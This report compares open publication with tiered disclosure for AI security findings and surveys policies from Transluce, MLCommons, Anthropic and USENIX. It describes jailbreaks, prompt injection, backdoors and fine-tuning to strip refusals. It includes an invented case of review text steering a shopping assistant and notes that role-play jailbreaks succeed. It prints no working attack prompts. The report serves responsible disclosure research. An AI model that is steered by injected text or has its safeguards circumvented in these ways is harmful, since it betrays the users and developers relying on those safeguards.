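# Publishing lower-risk AI security findings: ordinary academic practice and tiered disclosure compared

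## What an AI security finding contains and what can be held back

An AI security finding shows that someone can deliberately make an AI system fail, leak information or misbehave. Researchers usually publish these findings as computer scientists publish most things, in an open paper with the code attached. Developers can use the paper to repair the system, but attackers can also use it to repeat the attack, so even a lower-risk finding requires a decision about how much to publish. A finding is lower-risk if those deciding judge that publishing it in full would give attackers little they don't already have or enable only limited harm.

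The main kinds of finding have fairly settled names, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines them. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model misreads it, as when changes to a stop sign lead a vision system to classify it as a speed limit sign. A jailbreak is an input crafted to make a model give output that its safeguards are meant to block, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Prompt injection inserts instructions into material that an application passes to a model along with the developer's own instructions. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of a model's training data. A backdoor, a form of poisoning, makes the model behave as the attacker chose whenever a particular pattern appears in its input. Training data extraction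 gets a model to reproduce pieces of its training data, which can include private information.

The victim depends on the kind of attack. When someone jailbreaks a chatbot, the user is the attacker. When an attacker plants instructions in an email that someone else's assistant will read, the assistant's user is the victim and has the most to gain from a warning. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader term "flaw" for any condition that allows a system to violate a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone meant harm. A security finding is narrower because it involves an attacker.

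### The layers of a finding

An invented example shows what a finding consists of. An online shop runs an assistant that reads customer reviews and recommends products. A research team finds that certain sentences, planted in a review, make the assistant recommend a particular teapot whatever the customer asked for. The team writes a program to generate and test such sentences. When the team tries the best ones on the assistants of five shops, three recommend the teapot.

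| Layer | In the teapot case | What a reader gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the weakness | Text in a review can steer the assistant | Shops know to check; attackers know to look |
| General mechanism | The model does not separate reviews from instructions | An idea of which other products share the problem |
| Algorithm | The steps for generating and selecting sentences | A skilled programmer can rebuild the attack |
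| Code | The working program | Anyone able to run it can produce fresh sentences |
| Exact prompts | The sentences that worked | Anyone can copy them, until a shop blocks them |
| Harmful outputs | The assistant's praise of the teapot | Here, nothing; in other cases, dangerous instructions |
| Results by system | Which three shops failed, and how often | Buyers can compare shops; attackers can pick a target |

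The team can decide separately whether to publish each of the finding's seven layers. It could announce the weakness and explain the mechanism while keeping the sentences private, or print the sentences and leave out the names of the shops. With a jailbreak that draws out weapons advice, the outputs may be the most dangerous layer, and a paper can report that the model complied without reproducing what it wrote.

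Security researchers care most about operational detail, meaning the exact prompts, templates, code and settings that let someone repeat the attack directly. These are largely the same files as the artifacts scientists care about, which are whatever a reader needs beyond the paper's text to check it, such as code, data, prompts, models or logs. However carefully the paper is drafted, a rival teapot maker can exploit the teapot result with the same program a sceptical colleague would use to confirm it.

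Readers can sometimes reconstruct one layer from another. Someone who has the prompts can often guess the mechanism, and someone who has the algorithm can write the code. Partnership on AI, a multistakeholder organisation that has gathered advice on publishing risky research, describes a cautionary scenario in which a team withholds part of its work but misjudges which parts are safe to publish, and a student reverse-engineers the whole from what it released. The organisation accordingly claims only that partial release makes misuse harder and less convenient, which reduces the number of people able to attempt it and delays misuse. Uplift, the extra ability that information gives someone who wants to do harm, therefore depends on what the reader already has. The teapot code gives much more uplift to a shopkeeper who cannot program than to a professional who has read the algorithm.

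For each layer, authors can also choose when to release it, to whom and on what terms. Partnership on AI describes waiting for a countermeasure, releasing on a date announced in advance, and releasing in response to an outside event, such as another group being about to publish similar work. Authors can adopt an "ask for access" policy, or share files under a contract that forbids passing them on. The teapot team might send its sentences to the three shops at once, give the code to academics who apply, and put the mechanism in a public paper.

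Proposals for handling dangerous jailbreaks already divide findings this way. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, propose that the confidentiality agreements in developers' testing programmes cover full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers would remain free to describe their work at a high level once a fix is in place or an agreed period has passed.

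### Coordinated disclosure in software security

Software security has long had a routine for announcing flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder first reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the company responsible for the software. The vendor then has an agreed period, the embargo, to prepare a fix. Afterwards the vendor, the finder or both publish the flaw, with advice on protecting affected systems.

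According to *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025), attackers have every reason to turn a fresh disclosure into a working attack, while defenders are busy with alerts and incidents and install patches on a schedule. The delay gives defenders a head start, which lets researchers be open without helping attackers. If the manufacturer has gone out of business, the finder may publish directly or tell only a computer emergency response team. One such team, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, has received reports and coordinated fixes among vendors since 1988.

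Coordinated disclosure is mainly a rule about when to publish. It relies on a patch to make the details safe, so the finder can normally publish them once the patch is out. Lent and colleagues count open-access publication as public disclosure, so a researcher who posts an attack on a preprint server without first telling anyone has skipped coordinated disclosure altogether.

Extending the routine to AI is a fairly recent idea. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed an equivalent for machine learning that would cover any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. By then, software had some thirty years of disclosure practice, but the paper cited only two machine-learning entries recognised by MITRE, which runs the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The routine still fits AI only partly. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy*, which governs how the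 company catalogues security vulnerabilities, excludes jailbreaks and directs reporters to separate channels. A universal flaw can also affect many developers at once, and Longpre and colleagues point out that recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the finder has to notify each company separately.

### Flaws without a patch

A flaw is patchable if the affected developer can fix it in systems already in use. Most flaws in ordinary software are patchable, and SQL injection is the textbook example. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's input separate from the commands so that the database can never execute it.

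Prompt injection looks similar and has no such remedy. A language model receives the developer's instructions and the untrusted text as one sequence and predicts what comes next; nothing inside it marks some words as commands and others as data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, concludes that developers may never fully mitigate the problem. They can train models to give priority to the developer's instructions, mark off untrusted text, and limit what a deceived system is able to do, all of which lowers the risk without ending it. (Even a complete remedy can be slow to spread. SQL injection came to light in the 1990s, and attacks peaked only around 2010.)

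The difficulty extends beyond prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues call the design of defences against attacks on machine learning "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process", because for many tasks no provably secure algorithm exists. They also report a theoretical result that if a language model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. Training that only makes the behaviour rarer therefore leaves the model open to attack, though it can make an attack take more effort than most attackers will put in.

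Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more optimistic. They say a company that learns of a jailbreak can usually fix it, and they dispute Google's position that such repairs need long-term work across disciplines, since some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The two views can be reconciled, because a developer can often stop a known attack and close variants of it without fixing the underlying weakness. This matters for publication because exact prompts may lose most of their value to an attacker within weeks of a fix, while a good description of the mechanism, or a program that searches for new prompts, can stay useful long after.

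The problem is harder for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer of a hosted model can protect every user at once by adding a filter on its own servers, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot change copies on other people's machines. It can release an improved version, but the old copies will still work. Anyone with a copy can also retrain it to remove its refusals, a technique that Vassilev and colleagues list as fine-tuning circumvention.

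An embargo does less good for downloaded models, since no fix released at the end of it will reach every copy. An attack on such a model stays usable for as long as the copies exist, which is a reason to withhold the details. But the businesses running those copies must build their own protection, and they can hardly do so if nobody has described the attack to them.

### The debate over selective openness

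Computer scientists began arguing about this well before chatbots were widely used. In August 2018, Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* reported a disagreement over how to handle research that might cause harm. Brent Hecht of Northwestern University, who had co-written a proposal on the subject, thought researchers should publish such work along with a discussion of technologies or policies that could limit the damage. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security thought that in rare cases they should not publish it at all. Scharre's test was whether a result was hard to discover but easy to reproduce. Clark accepted that selective openness would slow research but thought the tradeoff worthwhile. A middle option, already under discussion, was to publish results but withhold code or training data that others could easily use to cause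 harm.

In 2019, OpenAI experimented with releasing its language model GPT-2 in stages. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tried asking authors for statements on the broader impact of their work. Partnership on AI held consultations over roughly the same period and found sharp disagreement. Some researchers thought the consequences of their work were outside their responsibility, while others felt responsible but did not know what to do.

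*Managing the Risks of AI Research*, a white paper published by Partnership on AI in May 2021, makes six recommendations, two for each of three groups. Individual researchers should state in their papers what the work contributes, why they did it, its likely consequences and how much computing power it used, and should make discussion of consequences a normal part of research. Heads of laboratories and other research leaders should review those consequences early in a project and commend people who identify harmful ones. Conferences and journals should have reviewers judge how seriously authors have engaged with consequences, and should set up a separate process, with experts from several disciplines, for papers that carry significant risk.

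Of Partnership on AI's recommendations, the closest to tiered disclosure concerns risky papers that otherwise deserve acceptance. It suggested redacting parts of these papers, releasing them in stages, or restricting the code to vetted individuals. The document mentions papers that demonstrate attacks only in a footnote, as a case where such measures could be particularly important, because researchers need to warn others without giving malicious users the means to attack. Most of the document concerns new capabilities such as facial recognition and synthetic video.

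The white paper warns that authors might play down serious risks to avoid rejection, that reviewers might mistake a completed form for evidence of safety, and that a published list of possible misuses might itself give somebody ideas. Reviewers would also struggle to tell a company's caution from its wish to protect a product. Partnership on AI saw a need for risk levels modeled on the biosafety levels used for laboratory work, but offered only an incomplete list of factors that might place research in a higher level. Its guidance for researchers still starts from the view that publishing as openly as possible is probably the responsible course in most cases.

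This report compares two ways to publish lower-risk findings. In ordinary academic practice, researchers publish the finding in an open paper with its code, so every reader gets the same material. In tiered disclosure, they publish the result and its general mechanism but share the prompts, code and configurations only with vetted readers. In either case, they can also notify the developer before publication.

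## How lower-risk findings are told apart from higher-risk ones

Researchers have to judge how risky a finding is before choosing between an open paper and tiered disclosure, but they have no standard test for this. Several organisations published their own tests in 2026, for different purposes. An evaluator needed to know when to warn developers, a benchmark team had to decide how much detail to report in its results, and an AI company wanted a common scale for discussing jailbreaks with governments. The tests classify trivial findings the same way but differ, sometimes sharply, on serious flaws that are hard to fix.

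### Fixable flaws and all the others

The strictest definition is in Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which the non-profit, an independent evaluator of AI systems, issued as version 1.0 in August 2026. Transluce divides the flaws it finds into security vulnerabilities and "behavioral flaws". A security vulnerability has to be reproducible and has to meet three conditions:

- It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
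- Malicious actors could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful uplift.
- A specific technical fix exists, and applying it is feasible.

Ordinary cybersecurity vulnerabilities, such as a bug that exposes other people's data, generally count as higher-risk. Transluce expects only a "small minority" of weaknesses in a model's safeguards to count as higher-risk. These either involve high-priority dangers, such as biological weapons or offensive hacking, or are broad enough to be used for such purposes, like universal jailbreaks.

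Most of what Transluce assesses therefore counts as behavioral. These flaws include sycophancy (a model's habit of flattering its users), manipulation, hate speech, extremism and the sexual grooming of minors. Transluce decides case by case whether to publish such a flaw and whether to warn the developer first. It considers whether a fix exists or the flaw is an unsolved scientific problem, whether the developer is likely to act in the time available, and whether withholding the finding would protect the public. Publishing may do more good if consumers can use the finding to choose a safer product and attackers would learn little from it.

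The "behavioral" category includes serious harms such as grooming. Because a security vulnerability must meet all three conditions, a flaw that nobody can fix falls outside the strict class however much harm it does. Prompt injection, for example, can expose someone's private messages. A particular injection meets the fix condition if a filter can block it, but the underlying weakness has no known complete remedy, so on a strict reading it does not meet that condition.

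The condition makes sense for Transluce's purpose. Transluce normally reports a security vulnerability to the developer first and generally publishes within 60 days, but early notice is of little use to a developer who has no fix to install. Still, a researcher would be seriously mistaken to assume that a finding is safe to publish with its code just because it doesn't count as a security vulnerability.

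Transluce handles dangerous flaws, whether lower-risk or higher-risk, through an exception for information hazards, meaning information whose release would foreseeably do more harm than good. Its examples include specific details that would help someone produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons materials, and other content that would mainly benefit attackers, "especially for open weight models" and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch. Transluce may also tell the developer more than it tells the public. When a flaw has no fix, there is thus less reason to give advance notice and more reason to withhold operational detail.

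The exception covers individual pieces of information, so Transluce can announce that a downloadable model fails while withholding the prompts that cause the failure. Transluce "may" withhold such material based on its own estimate of the harm, and it has set no threshold for that harm.

A withheld prompt is not necessarily dangerous, because Transluce may also hold back some of its attack strings under a separate exception for evaluation integrity. This lets it check later whether a developer has fixed the general problem or only blocked the published examples.

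### The worst realistic harm

MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, judged the material in its *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) by the worst harm that could realistically follow from it, rather than the harm they would typically expect. The researchers tested eight open-weight models with known jailbreaks across eleven categories of hazard, including hate, privacy, violent crime and indiscriminate weapons. They treated every decision to disclose as irreversible because nobody can recall a published result.

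For each hazard they considered six factors:

- how severe the harm would be;
- how many people it could reach;
- whether anyone could reverse it;
- whether the content has a lawful purpose;
- whether attackers lack information, as opposed to materials or money;
- how sophisticated the people likely to act on it are.

How risky a finding is depends largely on what attackers lack. If the hard part of a crime is obtaining the materials, a model that explains the procedure adds little. Indiscriminate weapons received close scrutiny because their worst outcomes are catastrophic and difficult to contain, and because the main obstacle for attackers is a lack of specialised knowledge. Attackers' sophistication is harder to apply as a criterion, because skilled attackers can do more damage but unskilled ones gain more from complete instructions.

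Maple and colleagues did not always favour secrecy when a category scored high on these factors. Because child sexual exploitation is the only category whose content has no lawful purpose, it received as much scrutiny as weapons. Child-safety experts advised that results for each named model would be valuable to organisations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons expects to publish those results in future releases if it can attach reliable margins of error. For weapons, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all the models. The factors measure how bad the harm could be, but disclosure also depends on who could use the information to prevent it.

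Maple and colleagues distinguish hazards from attacks. A hazard is a kind of harm, such as violent crime, and an attack is a technique for getting a model to contribute to it, such as role-play. The same technique can be used for many hazards. Across the benchmark, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack. The increases were largest for violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons, and role-play and template jailbreaks were among the most successful techniques. Demonstrating a technique on harmless content therefore shows very little about how harmful the technique is.

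Maple and colleagues propose that publishers assess the weakness itself, as distinct from the hazard, by considering its severity, whether the attack transfers to other models, whether someone could run it at scale, whether developers can patch it, and its possible downstream effects. They also ask whether a given release only documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. This question comes closest to the distinction between ordinary publication and tiered disclosure because it applies to each layer of a finding separately. For example, a success rate documents a weakness, but a working template may let people use an attack they could not have built themselves.

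### How much evidence a risk judgement needs

Calling a finding "lower-risk" is a claim that publishing it will not lead to serious harm, which is hard to establish. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that most AI research sets out to show what a system can do, whereas safety research has to show what a system cannot be made to do. One success is enough to prove a capability, but however many attacks have failed, the next may still work.

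Navaie argues for proportionality, meaning that a safety claim should require more evidence when the consequences of its being wrong would be more severe and harder to reverse. The paper proposes a code of eight principles based on this idea, with a tiered scheme for applying them, a four-level ladder of disclosure and a procedure for adjudicating information hazards. It classifies claims about systems, whereas Transluce classifies flaws and Maple and colleagues classify hazards.

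Attack papers fit the code a little awkwardly because their main claim is that a system fails, which a single reproducible failure can show. Proportionality matters more for the judgement that accompanies the release. Authors who post code for fooling an obsolete spam filter need only a sentence of justification. Authors who post a jailbreak for a current chatbot on the grounds that it yields only mild content are claiming that it will not yield worse, and they should have tested that claim.

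The principle is also in tension with the caution of Maple and colleagues. For more dangerous subjects, Navaie would have outsiders check more, while MLCommons would release less to the public. Both demands can be met only if some outsiders see material that the public does not.

### A severity scale for cyber jailbreaks

The most detailed scale came out of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. In June 2026 the government cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the cause was an alleged narrow jailbreak that affected the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had concluded the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks, and that the company was working on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in its Glasswing security programme. Resilient Cyber's *Do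 We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the resulting scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

The early draft that Anthropic published that summer rates Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) on five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four axes to determine its level.

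| Axis | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond existing tools | Output at the level of a domain expert, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | The technique works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes great effort and skill with language models | The model does most of the work |
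| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, it is graded CJS-0 and the process ends. Otherwise the grader adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. Graders can raise this level if they think it understates the danger, but they cannot lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single output that is alarming in itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with other open findings; and a jailbreak with no near-term mitigation.

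Capability gain depends on what attackers already have. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software, which came to light in December 2021. It would rate a jailbreak as severe if the jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could. If a model found the flaw in the same way today, the capability gain would be zero, because every scanner already detects it. SecurityBrief UK drew a general rule from the example, which is that a technique is severe only if it goes beyond what is widely available or materially cuts the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires.

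This is close to the idea of a lower-risk finding, but CJS measures how dangerous a jailbreak is now, while an author needs to know how much more dangerous publication would make it. If a team spends months finding a jailbreak and tells only the developer, the jailbreak's discoverability score is zero. If the team then posts the full technique, the score rises to the maximum that day, so the team should grade the jailbreak as it would stand after release. CJS can also overstate the risk of publishing. A technique that has circulated on social media for a year has the maximum discoverability score, which may raise its overall rating, but a paper that describes it again would give attackers almost no new information.

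The scale also covers only cybersecurity. Anthropic leaves out cheating in games, fraud that involves no hacking, and techniques that make a model reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions it runs under. Anthropic publishes those instructions itself.

Other schemes have a wider reach. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes a scoring system from 0DIN, an AI security organisation, that covers illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright violations. Each module gives a score from 0 to 100 for how much prohibited content a model produced, and 0DIN combines these scores into a rating from 0 to 10. The amount of prohibited content is simpler to measure than uplift, but a model could score highly for reciting something available in any library. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November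 that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. Its criteria of capability gain, scope and ease of deployment are much like Anthropic's.

### Three findings under the tests

Three hypothetical findings show how much the choice of test matters. In the first, a team discovers that small spelling changes make a ten-year-old program, now used only as a classroom exercise, mistake hostile film reviews for friendly ones. In the second, a team gets a current chatbot to insult its user by asking it to play a rude character. In the third, a team finds a universal jailbreak that gets three hosted chatbots and one open-weight model to produce weapons instructions, among many other things.

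| Finding | Transluce | Maple and colleagues | Navaie | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review trick | Not a security vulnerability, since it offers no real uplift | Trivial harm | Little evidence needed to call it safe | Outside the scale |
| Insult prompt | Behavioral flaw, judged case by case | Mild harm, if the technique yields only insults | Some evidence needed that it yields nothing worse | CJS-0 |
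| Weapons jailbreak | Security vulnerability in the hosted chatbots, arguably not in the open-weight model | Greatest caution | Strongest evidence needed, with outside checks | No rating for the weapons content; possibly high if it also unlocks hacking |

The film-review trick is lower-risk by any of these standards, and researchers can post the code for it without much thought. Much academic work on adversarial examples is similar.

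The tests give different results for the weapons jailbreak, mainly because of the open-weight model. Nobody can patch the copies already downloaded, so that part of the finding seems to fail Transluce's fix condition, even though Transluce names universal jailbreaks as an example of a security vulnerability. The hosted chatbots might fail it too if, as Google holds, repairing jailbreaks takes long-term work. Maple and colleagues treat the inability to patch downloaded copies as a reason for greater concern. Anthropic would treat it as a reason to raise the rating, but its scale doesn't cover chemical or biological instructions, so a jailbreak that yielded those and no help with hacking would get no meaningful score. The disagreement about labels matters less in practice, because Transluce would probably use its information-hazard exception to keep the prompts private, and MLCommons would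 withhold them too.

The insult prompt is harder to classify. Judged by what the chatbot wrote, the finding is about as mild as a jailbreak can be, since anyone can write an insult unaided. But role-play was among the most effective techniques in the MLCommons tests, and the same prompt with a different request might produce something far worse. Researchers can find out only by asking the chatbot for dangerous material. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, that breaks developers' usage policies, and legal protections for good-faith researchers may not clearly apply. A team could easily call its finding lower-risk only because it never tested a more dangerous request.

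There is a reasonable case for publishing a new role-play jailbreak even if it works on weapons requests. Such jailbreaks have been public for years, so another example gives attackers little they lack. This is a good argument for describing the technique, but a weaker one for printing a new prompt that works on current models, because that saves the reader the trouble of finding one. The team could reasonably publish everything if the developer has blocked the prompt, and withhold the exact wording if it has not.

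### Who does the grading

Whichever test is used, the person applying it usually has an interest in the result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mainly criticize developers, who grade the jailbreaks that outsiders report to them, often using rubrics the outsiders cannot see. The rubrics also vary, so a top-severity flaw at one company "might barely raise an eyebrow" at another. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to rate successful jailbreaks as less severe. They may also fear lawsuits. Legal scholars have warned since 2024 that a developer's written record of its model's dangers could help plaintiffs prove negligence.

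The evidence that developers under-grade findings is weak. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for several leading developers, and reports that they listen but dispute the severity of its findings. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. That is evidence of alarming neglect rather than under-grading, since the company does not appear to have graded the report at all. Both men also have a stake, because they find jailbreaks and want developers to take them seriously. Outsiders cannot tell how often developers under-grade findings, because the companies do not publish the figures.

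Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish a rubric detailed enough for an expert in, say, biosecurity to judge whether a submission is high-severity. A researcher who disagrees with a grade should be able to appeal to an independent expert. If the company overrides the expert, its leadership should have to sign off, and the override should appear in published statistics, so that habitual under-grading damages the company's reputation. In the longer run, they want a third-party clearinghouse to do the grading. It would use one rubric written with input from all the leading developers, and outside specialists would check the most dangerous outputs.

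They welcome CJS as a start, and it meets part of their complaint because the criteria are public and a company cannot quietly lower a score after adding up the axes. But the company still chooses the score for each axis, and a zero for capability gain decides the rating by itself. That zero depends on a judgement about which tools attackers already have, and the developer and the finder may well disagree about that. Anthropic also had a clear interest in a scale that rates narrow jailbreaks low, because one of its models had just been suspended over an allegedly narrow one. This doesn't make the scale wrong, but it is a good reason to let someone else apply it. A rating system from the Frontier Model Forum would make the companies' ratings more consistent, but the companies would still have an interest in the result.

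Authors also grade their own findings, and their incentives are more mixed. A high risk grade brings attention and perhaps a bounty, but a low one lets them post their code and avoid awkward questions from reviewers. Partnership on AI worried about this temptation to grade low. Public rubrics would help here too, because readers could see how authors reached a grade and dispute it. Appeals are harder to arrange. An independent expert needs the prompts and outputs to judge a jailbreak, so an appeal requires a confidential channel like the ones used in tiered disclosure.

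MLCommons offers a partial model. Before publication, it showed its preliminary results and disclosure plan to working-group members and outside experts, and child-safety specialists in Europe and North America reviewed its approach to the category in their field. MLCommons made the final decision itself, but it adopted a rule, suggested by a member organisation, that sensitive results must carry margins of error.

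Outside checking of this kind seems to be rare. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, three of them on red-teaming and safety evaluation, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an audit or an outside test of its central claim. Navaie was the only coder, and with so few papers, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as about 28%.

Some evidence suggests that graders with a shared rubric can agree. In a trial of Navaie's proposed code on eight published papers, agreement (κ) was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Those papers were about alignment in general, and the rubric scored how well they documented their claims, so the result is weak evidence on whether two experts would give the same jailbreak the same severity rating. Maple and colleagues found that their human raters agreed more than expected about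 whether a response was unsafe, but the language models they used as judges tended to label safe responses unsafe. A developer or author who automates the grading may therefore overstate how often an attack works, and would still need a person to decide how much harm it could do.

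## What conferences require of an ordinary attack paper

Computer scientists publish mainly through conferences, which review papers as journals do in other fields. By default, conferences expect authors to share the material behind their results, and the stricter ones make authors justify anything they hold back. Conferences do not ask authors to rate an attack's severity on a scale like the ones proposed in 2026.

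The four leading security conferences are USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (ACM CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). USENIX Security has the strictest rules on code and data, so it is the best example for following a paper from start to finish.

### From preprint to proceedings

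If the team that got shopping assistants to recommend a teapot sent its paper to USENIX Security 2027, which meets in Denver that August, it would have to follow the rules in USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026).

Researchers can publish an attack paper before any reviewer sees it, and many first post their work on arXiv, a server for papers that have not been through peer review. USENIX lets authors post a preprint, give talks, and disclose vulnerabilities to vendors or the public during the review, as long as they don't appear to be revealing their identity to the reviewers. IEEE S&P also permits preprints but asks authors not to advertise their results widely. NDSS neither encourages nor forbids preprints. None of the three tells authors to leave operational detail out of a preprint, so a complete attack, including its prompts, can be public for months before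 a reviewer considers whether it should be.

USENIX Security has two rounds of submissions a year. In the first round for 2027, papers were due on August 25, 2026 and artifacts three days later. Every paper must have an appendix headed "Open Science", which describes the artifacts and how to get them or explains why the authors cannot provide them. The teapot team would list its sentence-generating program, the sentences and the logs of what the five assistants recommended. Because authors and reviewers are supposed to be anonymous to each other, the team must host the files on an anonymous site that does not track visitors. The team cannot change the files after the artifact deadline.

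A program committee of researchers reviews and selects the papers. Only members assigned to a paper may open its artifacts, which they may use only to evaluate the paper and must keep as confidential as the manuscript. USENIX scheduled early rejections for October 6, author replies for November 5 to 12, and decisions for December 3. It accepts some papers on condition that the authors make small changes, which a reviewer called a shepherd must approve.

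Every acceptance also depends on the artifacts. Authors must make public every submitted artifact that can be public, and the final paper must include a permanent link to them. A separate artifact evaluation committee then checks that the artifacts are available. Authors can also ask the committee to test whether the artifacts work and reproduce the results. Such tests may matter more now that USENIX has stopped accepting replication papers, which it invited for the 2026 symposium.

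The permanent link makes a release hard to reverse if authors later decide they misjudged the risk. For the 2026 symposium, USENIX required platforms built for long-term storage, such as Zenodo, and refused personal websites and GitHub. This is good for science, since code on a personal page tends to disappear when its author changes jobs.

Final versions of first-round papers are due on January 14, 2027, and USENIX posts them online after that date. Authors can ask USENIX to hold a paper until the symposium opens on August 11, about seven months later, which could give a developer time to finish a repair. Second-round papers, which authors submit in January 2027, all appear on the opening day.

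### The exception for "adversarial risk"

USENIX accepts some reasons for not publishing everything, such as licensing restrictions, "adversarial risk" and harm to study subjects. It does not define adversarial risk or say how large the risk has to be. The teapot team could keep its sentences private and publish the rest, arguing that three shops are still vulnerable and that anyone could paste the sentences into a review.

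A team that considers its prompts too dangerous to publish is normally still expected to show them to a few reviewers. USENIX asks authors to submit private artifacts "if at all possible" and to note in the appendix which ones will stay private. Its list of reasons for not submitting an artifact at all is shorter, and includes nondisclosure agreements and legal constraints but not adversarial risk.

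The ordinary rules already give the public only the paper and the harmless files, while reviewers also get the operational detail. But reviewers may use that detail only to judge the paper, so this arrangement doesn't help a researcher who wants to repeat the attack a year later.

For the 2026 symposium, USENIX suggested a way to serve such researchers. It recommended that authors put sensitive artifacts in a restricted-access repository, such as Zenodo offers, so that readers have to request the files. Authors still had to publish everything else, in a second repository if necessary, and USENIX would withdraw acceptance from those who restricted harmless files. Under these rules, the teapot team could have restricted its sentences and published its logs and analysis scripts openly. This amounts to tiered disclosure, except that the authors decide who gets access and USENIX gave them no criteria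 for doing so.

In 2026, reviewers also had to approve the authors' reasons for withholding an artifact. If they disagreed, the authors had to submit it or have the paper rejected. USENIX listed interview transcripts and zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that have no fix yet) as material that authors might have ethical grounds to keep private. Authors with a good reason to withhold one file were still expected to share the others, so a team with a proprietary dataset was expected to publish its source code. Under USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy*, authors who fail to share their artifacts publicly and permanently risk immediate rejection, even after a conditional acceptance.

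The open-science rules require authors to explain why they withhold material. A team that posts a working attack in full has complied, and need not explain why the release is safe unless someone raises the matter in the ethics review. Authors who are unsure about a risk therefore have a practical reason to release everything, since withholding requires more explanation and risks rejection.

USENIX has changed the wording of the exception in a way that matters for AI. In the 2026 call, it let authors withhold artifacts to stop others from misusing attack methods "before defenses are deployed". That wording assumes the problem ends when the vendor ships a patch, so it fits badly with a jailbreak of an open-weight model, where the problem is permanent. The 2027 phrase, "adversarial risk", has no time limit and covers such a jailbreak more naturally. USENIX did not mention the new wording in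 its summary of the main changes, so it may only have been shortening the text.

Outside reviewers can also check artifacts that are withheld from the public. In 2026, authors who could not publish their artifacts could still ask USENIX to certify that the artifacts worked and reproduced the paper's results. At least two members of the artifact committee examined each submission, and they had to keep it confidential and retain no part of it afterwards. Readers could then know that someone outside the team had run the attack, even if it stayed secret. IEEE S&P allows delayed release, for example for exploits under embargo, but it will not evaluate artifacts that authors never intend to release, so a team that plans to keep its prompts private permanently cannot earn a badge for them.

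### The ethics appendix

Conferences began asking about ethics partly because security researchers were not raising it themselves. According to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025), authors may neglect the ethical implications of their work because they are unaware of them. In 2025, USENIX Security became the first of the four leading conferences to require an ethics section in every paper.

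In the 2026 version of the appendix, USENIX expected authors to identify everyone the research might affect, including the research team and society at large, and to describe the possible harms and what they had done to reduce them. Authors also had to explain separately why they decided to do the research and why they decided to publish it. The chairs could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing or inadequate.

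For 2027, USENIX "strongly" encourages the appendix but does not require it. It expects papers using "established research approaches" to usually need limited ethical analysis, and wants authors and reviewers to focus on new or substantial risks. Reviewers will still assess the ethics of every paper and can ask for more information. The conference can reject a paper on ethical grounds.

This saves unnecessary work on most lower-risk attack papers. The film-review trick, for example, fools an obsolete classroom program and hardly needs a page on its consequences for society. But an established research approach can still produce a novel finding. A team might use a well-known method of generating jailbreaks and find one that works on every current chatbot. Under the 2026 guidelines, which USENIX still recommends, authors should not assume that the ethical analysis of a similar earlier paper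 applies to their own, because circumstances may differ and the balance of benefit and harm can change over time.

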